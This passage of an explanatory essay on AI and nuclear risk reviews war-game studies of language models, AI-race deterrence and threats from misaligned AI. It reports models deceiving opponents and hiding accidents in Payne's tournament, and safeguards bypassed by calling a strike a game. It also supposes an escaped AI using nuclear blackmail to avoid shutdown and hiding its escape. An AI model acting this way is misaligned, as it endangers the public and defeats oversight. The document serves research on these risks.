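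Horowitz also thinks many warnings about AI assume that armed forces will behave foolishly, when in fact they want their weapons to work and test them strictly. Such testing is less reassuring for AI that helps officers make decisions. Officers may adopt such a system because it works well nearly all the time, and it may fail only in a crisis unlike any of its tests.

Horowitz thinks the effect of AI depends most on how confident states are in their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure it can retaliate later can wait for more evidence before acting on a warning, even a fairly convincing one, and has less reason to automate its response. If it expects to lose its missiles in the first attack, it feels pressure to act on weak evidence. The states with the most vulnerable forces are therefore likely to be the most tempted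 to take risks with AI. AI could help such a state, for example by enabling uncrewed submarines that stay at sea for months and are hard to destroy, but these would have no crew to question a mistaken order.

The balance also depends on whether people's trust matches what the system can do. According to Horowitz, people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and about the right amount only later. If he is right, the early years of AI in nuclear warning could be more dangerous than the later ones, even if the software improves steadily.

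Armed forces could adopt some fairly simple safeguards, such as keeping a sensor feed that bypasses the AI. The Federation of American Scientists suggests requiring new testing and approval before a tool meant for a minor task is used for a more sensitive one, and testing officers and software together under realistic conditions. For instance, an air force could insert false alarms into exercises and count how often officers believed them with and without AI. Officers who know they are in an exercise may behave differently, but the results would be a better guide than the invented figures of 1% and 20% in the warning example.

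## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Language models often threaten to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but how often they use them depends heavily on the design of the test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament of 21 games, and at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of them. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on separate crises, and each model recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2% of its answers.

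None of these researchers proposes that a model should make nuclear decisions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the benchmark's announcement, rejects the idea outright. The researchers worry that automation bias could give a model's advice too much influence in intelligence and planning, where armed forces already use language models.

### The first games, and an attempt to calm them

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave language models control of eight invented nations in a 14-day crisis. Each day, every nation picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.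 Companies have since replaced all five models, but other researchers have reused the game.

Elbaum and Panter used it to test whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its instructions or its temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The table shows the average score per nation over ten simulations of each version.

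| Version | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Added request to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Added request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The nations took about six nuclear actions in total over the ten simulations of the original version, and none when the instructions asked them to think about de-escalation. These are large effects for a change that takes a minute to make, but ten simulations with one small model aren't enough to establish how well it would work elsewhere.

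Elbaum and Panter's results give only limited support to their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. If fifty extra words can make a model escalate less, other words can make it escalate more, and an officer in a crisis may not know which effect her wording will have. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is mild. The score also doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a nation that gave in to every threat would score well.

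### Payne's tournament

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

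In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It declared what it intended to do.
4. It chose what it would actually do, which could be something else.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. They chose from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, eleven non-nuclear steps and ten nuclear ones. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but the models saw only the descriptions of the options.

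The table shows how often each model reached a given level. Each percentage is out of 14 appearances, because a model's game against a copy of itself counts as two.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
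| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The row for tactical use somewhat overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. It counts every choice at 450 or above, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats to destroy cities. A model that made such a threat without firing anything still counts as having used nuclear weapons. The differences between the models are also less certain than they look, since 86% is 12 of 14 appearances and 64% is 9 of 14.

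Payne also reports that the models deceived one another. Claude's low-level moves roughly matched its declarations 84% of the time, but in the middle of the escalation ladder it went further than it had declared 70% of the time. He reads this as a cunning way to build trust and then exploit it. However, according to his detailed account of the rules, players saw each other's declarations only after the turn, alongside the actions. A false declaration could therefore affect a player's reputation, but it could not mislead anyone about the move it accompanied.

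### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use more often, and won more often, when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached that level in 1 of 6 appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in all 8 appearances and won 6. If we treat the appearances as independent, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in nuclear use only about three times in 1,000.

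Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute ban on it. He could not check this, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training. If he is right, a safety test without time pressure could miss how the model behaves when it is about to lose.

The two groups of games differed in more than the deadline, as Payne acknowledges. In one scenario with a deadline, according to intelligence reports, the enemy was about to launch and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and the instructions included the phrase "all options must be considered". Such texts might lead a model to escalate even without a deadline.

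The best evidence that the deadline itself affected the models' choices comes from a milder scenario, a contest for mining rights. Whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike, and won by launching a limited one. The game ended there, so the other side could not retaliate, whereas a real president who ordered a strike at a deadline would still have to deal with what followed.

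### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne built accidents into the game to represent technical failures, garbled orders and unauthorised actions. Whenever a model chose a move at the nuclear levels, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the computer would replace it with a move one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the risk of miscalculation the model had reported. The model was told that its move had been replaced by accident, but its opponent saw only the higher move.

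Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models' instructions prompted them to consider explaining accidents in their public statements, but none ever told an opponent that a move had been unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. Gemini, for instance, reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was and that it could use this reputation to keep its gains.

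This part of the tournament is the most relevant to unintended war, because governments in a real crisis would also have to decide whether to admit a mistake and whether to believe the other side's admission. The silence is easy to explain within the game, though, because an admission would have given up an advantage and the opponent could not have checked it.

According to Payne's main text, accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), one step below the top of the scale. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes (725), and the largest possible accident raised that action three steps to an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario in which the enemy seemed about to launch.

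Four of the paper's footnotes contradict this, since they say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. The main text is more convincing because it names the original choices, and because the model's written reasoning in the second game describes strikes on military targets that avoid cities. The footnotes may record the move as it stood after the accident. The difference matters because a model that decides to destroy cities needs different safeguards from one that takes a dangerous step that an accident then escalates, although choosing a move one step short of full nuclear war leaves very little margin for accidents.

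### Did the rules reward escalation?

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move they made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have led the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Territory moved each turn towards the side that had chosen the higher step, in proportion to the gap:

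change in territory ∝ own step − opponent's step

Whatever the opponent did, escalating further usually gained a side more territory that turn, and making a concession gained it less. There were exceptions, such as a threat to destroy cities, which counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. A side that got far enough ahead won immediately. Escalation had a drawback, because fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians. A full nuclear attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

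The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. A leader who conceded in that game would have lost territory under the rules and risked losing allies, so the models' refusal to concede is weak evidence about how they would advise a government that could gain from a compromise.

Another war game gives some support to this explanation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players could set their own aims and describe any move they liked, and they avoided war. They avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

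League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by the game cause the escalation more than anything in the models does. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation, that models learn from a literature that covers coercion and deterrence much more than how crises calm down. Both explanations could be right, because a model told to win may draw on the strategies it has read most about. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their results cannot settle what causes the escalation.

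The results are concerning even if the simulations' rules explain most of the escalation, because governments also tell their planners to win. An officer may ask a model how to recover lost territory without mentioning that she would rather lose it than start a nuclear war.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and his co-authors, from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, tested models on a benchmark of questions instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios for it, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other countries from acquiring them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by placing different countries in the same situations and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each question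 to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. There was no correct answer. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended a strike. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended one most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

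The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for models advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some of the difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

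The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This sounds worse than it is, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs in only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of cases. It is more worrying that for 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a question once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

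Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended a nuclear strike more often than any other model, so consistency doesn't make a model safe.

The fixed options limit what the benchmark can measure. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19% of the answers about escalation. Their alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure. The effect was larger for arms control. Every model that rejected the listed options there proposed cooperation with conditions, so the earlier refusals to cooperate by Gemini and GLM, in about 70% of their answers, may be less hostile than they look.

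### Why the benchmark's rates are so much lower than Payne's

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. The benchmark's figure is a share of answers, while Payne's is a share of games, and a model makes many choices in a game. Suppose a model chooses a nuclear strike in 2% of its decisions. Over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, the chance that it does so at least once is:

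1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28, or 28%

A model that struck as readily as the most strike-prone one in the benchmark would use nuclear weapons in more than a quarter of such games.

We can also calculate from Payne's figures that between about 4% and 11% of the models' choices were at the level of nuclear use. The models made about 650 choices. A table in his appendix counts 28 at that level, but it leaves out the 42 choices made on final turns, any of which could also have been at that level. The share is still higher than in the benchmark, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 86% and 2%.

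Differences in design probably explain most of the remaining gap between the two studies' results. In Payne's game, a model could see that it was losing to an opponent that kept escalating, and it could win by escalating further. In the benchmark, a model gave advice once, gained nothing from any option and never saw the consequences. A third of the steps on Payne's escalation ladder were also nuclear, and some of his scenarios presented nuclear weapons as the way to survive. Only one model, GPT-5.2, was tested in both studies, which may also account for some of the gap.

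The benchmark is the better guide to what a model might advise a real government when an officer first consults it. Payne's tournament is more informative about a long crisis in which the model follows events for days and its earlier advice has failed. Neither includes the people who would read the advice and could reject it.

### The same question in Japanese

Changing the language can matter as much as changing the model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in an invented contest over a resource. Each model advised Alpha, a country whose leaders expected it to win. After nine rounds of escalation, Alpha had armed its nuclear weapons. Its rival, Beta, had none and could not retaliate, so a launch in the tenth and last round guaranteed victory at no risk. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

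Touchent varied how badly Alpha needed the strike, asked the models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often some of the models launched.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far behind | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, far behind | 90% | 43% |
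| Gemini 3.1 Pro, far ahead | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, far ahead | 100% | 97% |

Running the simulation in Japanese reduced launches only in models that already held back in some English runs. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched almost every time in every language. Gemini 3 Flash launched somewhat less often, but switching to Japanese did not reduce its launches either.

Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the instructions into Japanese, and its translation might have sounded milder than the English. Touchent tested this with Claude Sonnet in the situation where Alpha was far ahead. He kept the instructions in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, a difference that a milder translation can't explain.

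In the same test, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs when it had no instruction about how to reason. Adding a sentence that told it to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93%. The crisis itself hadn't changed, so we can learn little about a model from a single launch rate unless we also know exactly what the researchers asked it.

Touchent suggests that Japanese carries associations from the atomic bombings, because the model's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral duty or millions of lives. This may partly explain the result, but French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was far ahead. Switching from English can also increase launches. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and in every French and Portuguese run.

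The test is weak evidence about deterrence, since Beta could not retaliate. It measures whether a model will destroy a defenceless country to win a game. GPT-5.2 nearly always would, although it was the most restrained of the three models in Payne's tournament when there was no deadline. A model's restraint in one game is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

### Would people do any better?

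None of these three studies put the same questions to people, so we can't tell how much of the escalation is specific to language models. People also launch missiles in strategy games with little remorse. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

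The best-known direct comparison of language models with national security experts is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which simulated a crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the result as the models being significantly more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues wrote more cautiously, in a passage Touchent quotes, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. The simulation had no nuclear options, so it didn't test whether experts would use nuclear weapons less readily than a model. The models are also several generations old.

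In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a more recent article for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. He supplied a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, then ran hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war rather than when their survival was at stake, and most strikes were limited. Stalemates and pauses were more common than victories, whereas all of Payne's games had a winner.

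Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. This gives some support for using models to explore how a war might develop, but the support is limited. The model had read lessons from human war games before it played, so we would expect some agreement. If people and models do behave alike, a model would not give a government a more cautious second opinion.

### Who decides what happened?

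In some war games, a language model also acts as referee. In the game Rivera's group designed, a model described the state of the world after each day, and the nations responded to that description. If one nation sends ships on an ambiguous patrol and the referee describes it as a blockade, the other nations will respond to a blockade that nobody ordered, and their responses will be recorded as escalation. Payne's game avoided this problem by using fixed rules to settle the outcome of each turn.

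Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists escalation through the referee's rulings as one of five ways war games with language models can fail. He argues that such games should not inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument, open to inspection, that a system is safe for a particular use. For now, he would use open-ended war games only to look for failures in models that might influence decisions. This seems right for the studies here, because starting a nuclear war for a trivial reason reveals a real weakness in a model, but behaving well in one game doesn't show that it would do so in a different game or in another language.

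### Newer models

Payne, Jensen and Touchent all tested models from before mid-2026, and Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the ones he tested. The newer models may be more or less restrained. GPT-5.2's results changed so much with the design of the test that we can't use them to predict how its successors will behave.

A test of conventional targeting provides some evidence about a newer model. Analysts at Vals combined simulations with real satellite and drone images from Ukraine and Iran, according to *Достаточно назвать боевые действия игрой*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина. Without being ordered to strike anything, the models regularly marked targets for attack, including civilians and surrendering soldiers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked a real Iranian school beside a military complex as a potential target in 69% of ordinary runs and in 72% of runs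 that presented the task as a game. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said such requests break its rules.

The two percentages for the school are nearly the same, so calling the task a game hardly affected which target the model picked. But when a model's safeguards blocked a request, the analysts could get round the refusal by saying that it was only a game. Touchent had similarly found that several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but made the same decision when it was presented as a move in a board game. Military staffs routinely plan through exercises and war games, so they could bypass these safeguards without meaning to.

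## Could superintelligence, or the race to build it, bring on nuclear war?

Superintelligence could contribute to nuclear war in three ways, two of which could happen before anyone had built it. A state might attack a rival's AI project because it feared that the rival would soon dominate it permanently. Governments that believed AI could find their hidden missiles might adopt more dangerous nuclear policies to protect them. Finally, a misaligned AI might provoke a nuclear war or order an attack itself.

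### Attacking before a rival gets too far ahead

In earlier arms races, a country could be well behind and still be safe. According to AI Frontiers, China's roughly 600 warheads deter the United States, which has 3,700. With AI, leaders may believe that whoever falls behind will never catch up and lose all power to resist, and that belief could lead to war even if it were wrong.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's superintelligence will end his country's independence, and regards nuclear war as five times as bad as losing independence. Suppose also that sabotage would certainly stop the rival's project, and that waiting carries no risk of nuclear war. He would then favour sabotage if it had less than a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war. If he thought losing independence was as bad as nuclear war, he would accept a risk of up to 50%. His decision depends heavily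 on what he expects superintelligence to do, and nobody has any experience of that.

States have attacked weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. States have also held back while rivals developed nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, and in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson decided against attacking China's nuclear programme weeks before China's first test. These cases suggest that a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state is unlikely, though a leader might fear a rival's superintelligence more than past leaders feared a rival's first bomb.

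### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival lasting dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from racing to superintelligence. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

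The argument applies even if the rival does not want to conquer anyone, because it might lose control of its superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to focus on "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Such a project could turn a small lead into a huge one, and people would have little chance to notice problems.

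The three men say they do not advocate attacks. They expect states to threaten sabotage anyway, and propose ways to make this less dangerous, such as agreeing in advance on the response to each action and letting inspectors into data centres.

Others had already proposed attacking data centres to prevent superintelligence. In 2023, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted the threat to enforce an agreement, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to make such threats without one.

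Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each, with the United States ahead and China trying to stop it:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down and doesn't risk a world war (about 60%).

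Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence by sabotage works roughly as Hendrycks and his colleagues expect. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That 17% includes outcomes far short of nuclear war, and all three inputs are one researcher's judgement. Still, someone can find the argument for deterrence fairly persuasive and also think the strategy has a substantial chance of ending in a dangerous confrontation.

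### How an attack on a data centre could escalate

Suppose China learns that an American company has handed its AI research over to AI systems, and disrupts the work with cyberattacks. The company moves to better-protected data centres, and Washington announces that it will treat further interference as an act of war. Chinese leaders conclude that they have only months left to stop the work and fire conventional missiles at the new sites. American satellites detect the launches but cannot tell what kind of warheads the missiles carry. The president must decide whether to wait for them to land, knowing that if they are nuclear, he may lose some of his own missiles.

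Even an attack that both sides recognise as conventional might seem more threatening than the attacker intended. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. For example, a power station that supplies a data centre may also supply a military base, so the target state might see an attack on it as the start of a larger war.

Delaney expects China to begin with small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But he points out that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. China might then have to do something more drastic to be believed.

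Better protection for data centres could make this problem worse. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, states could stop them only by threatening missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and his colleagues have therefore warned against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a major escalation. However, a project left open to foreign sabotage is also easier to steal from.

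### Would the threat keep the peace?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for normal behaviour. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that sabotage of AI has no such trigger. A company can automate its research one task at a time, so there may be no particular day when a rival should act.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without a precise one. They note that no state has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly how large an attack would bring a nuclear response. But a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, while an AI company may cross a rival state's red line during what it considers ordinary research. Governments may also have little time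 to agree on where the line is, because leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research, according to Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

A state might also be wrong about how far its rival's AI has advanced. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive material from the air. Some senior officials in Washington still took a while to accept that it had happened. A new superintelligence would leave no such trace. During the Cold War, Americans also believed in a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist, even though bombers reveal more about an air force than data centres do about AI.

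Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes early or mistaken attacks more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposals. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models. Inspections would give governments better information. But Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence. If governments did so before they had reliable inspections, leaders could find it easier to justify an attack based on bad intelligence.

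Another objection is that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, made this argument with colleagues. Hendrycks and Khoja quote it and reply that threats can still push a determined rival towards safer methods, and that the rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Here they are defending a more modest claim, that sabotage can slow a race and make it somewhat safer.

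The disagreement also depends on whether superintelligence could dominate a country that still had nuclear weapons. According to a commentary from LawAI, if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, so its rivals have much less reason to attack. But they will take great risks to preserve deterrence if AI undermines it.

### Could AI find every hidden missile?

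Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined this question in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs* and explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A state could remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all its nuclear weapons at once, by cutting its leaders off from their forces, or by shooting down the missiles it fired in reply. They think AI could help with each, but probably would not do any of them well enough to make an attack safe.

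Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, but modern submarines make very little of it and the ocean distorts it. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. AI might combine faint signals that a person would miss from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But this would take enormous numbers of sensors, as Horowitz also pointed out, and the other side could sabotage the sensors or use decoys that sound like submarines.

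In their interview with ChinaTalk, the former US officials Vaddi and McGuire disagree about whether AI could soon expose missile submarines. Vaddi does not think it is close to doing so, though he says that even a 10% increase in the risk to them could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. McGuire would not rely on submarines staying hidden for the next 5 to 10 years, because AI can work with a much weaker signal. He may be right about that, but AI can't analyse a signal that no sensor has picked up, so the number and range of the sensors will matter at least as much as the software.

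Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, are probably more vulnerable. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and AI is good at searching them. Some countermeasures are cheap, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving. In open country, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in by the time a missile arrives.

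An attacker would also have to find almost every weapon at once. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each of them, independently of the others:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even an attacker that found 99 out of 100 launchers would probably face nuclear retaliation. The AI's failures to find launchers would not be independent, because a decoy that fooled it once might fool it everywhere. The attacker would also have to destroy the missiles in silos and the submarines, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

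Winter-Levy and Lalwani are similarly doubtful about the other two approaches, missile defence and hacking command networks. The United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on missile defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. An attacker using AI to break into a command network could not test the software there without risking discovery. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia has its Perimeter system for a similar purpose.

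Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of the enemy's launchers. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, so an AI that helped destroy all but ten launchers would change little. But US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks this way has more reason to value an imperfect attack, which gives its rival more reason to fear one.

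### What frightened governments might do

The main danger may come from what states do to protect their weapons. Winter-Levy points out that launchers have more accidents when driven faster. A state that fears eavesdropping might communicate less with its forces, and one that fears losing its leaders might let junior commanders launch. These measures would help a state's weapons survive but make a mistaken launch more likely. A government could adopt them because of a rumour about a rival's AI, even if the AI did not work.

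AI could also help states hide their weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", filling an enemy's sensors with false information. An attacker that could not trust its information about the other side's forces would have good reason to hold back. But the Modern War Institute warns that the same uncertainty could encourage states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, so better deception might prevent a deliberate attack while making an accidental war more likely.

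The speed of progress matters most, because a state can respond to a gradual threat by building decoys or quieter submarines. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual deterrence, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before the other side had adapted. The Soviet Union was in a similar position between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking its submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all.

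A rival would see a new network of ocean sensors, but might not notice software that got more out of existing satellite images. It could therefore be vulnerable without knowing it, or wrongly believe that it was vulnerable. To attack, the stronger side would still have to risk its own cities on a system that had never faced a real test. Winter-Levy thinks leaders would hesitate, because they know what nuclear war would be like and know much less about living under a rival's superintelligence. This is a good reason to expect restraint from the side that is ahead, but a weaker reason to expect it from a side that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent.

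### What would a misaligned AI gain?

A misaligned AI would usually lose a great deal in a nuclear war. Most AI computing power is in the United States and China, and a nuclear war between them would destroy power grids and chip factories and kill many of the people who maintain them. According to one of the arguments Delaney collects, even a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set AI back by years. An AI that sought electricity as an instrumental goal could threaten the public's supply, but the same motive would give it a strong reason to avoid nuclear war.

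As in the electricity scenario, this reason would weaken once robots could replace the people an AI depends on. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an escaped AI that subdues humanity and then slowly rebuilds the infrastructure it needs. But even an AI that could survive a nuclear war would lose valuable equipment in one, and it would probably have less destructive ways to get what it wanted. It would therefore have more reason to prevent a nuclear war than to provoke one.

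An AI might nonetheless threaten a war that it did not want. Hendrycks and his colleagues also mention blackmail as something an escaped AI could attempt. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of avoiding shutdown if it does nothing, and an 80% chance if it makes a nuclear threat and no war follows. Suppose also that a war would certainly destroy it. The threat would improve its chances if the risk of war was below 87.5%. With a 79% chance of avoiding shutdown without the threat, it would gain only if that risk was below about 1%. An AI's need for computers therefore protects people much less when the AI expects to lose those computers anyway.

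It might also misjudge the risk. For instance, an AI could encourage distrust between two governments to keep them from cooperating to shut it down, and fail to foresee that one would launch a nuclear attack. Great intelligence would reduce such errors but not eliminate them, because the outcome could depend on a frightened president or a faulty radar. A less capable AI would be easier to stop but more likely to make this kind of mistake.

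An AI with only short-term aims, such as winning a battle by Friday, might not care about the loss. Similarly, GPT-5.2 had nothing left to protect when it launched a nuclear strike on the last turn of Payne's game over mining rights.

An AI could also provoke nuclear use without meaning to affect anyone's nuclear decisions. If China believed an American company had lost control of a superintelligence, it would have much the same reason to attack as if the United States were about to dominate it. Delaney lists nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude explosions over the United States among China's possible actions, though he considers them much less likely than cyberattacks. The AI might do everything it could to avoid such an attack, including hiding its escape.

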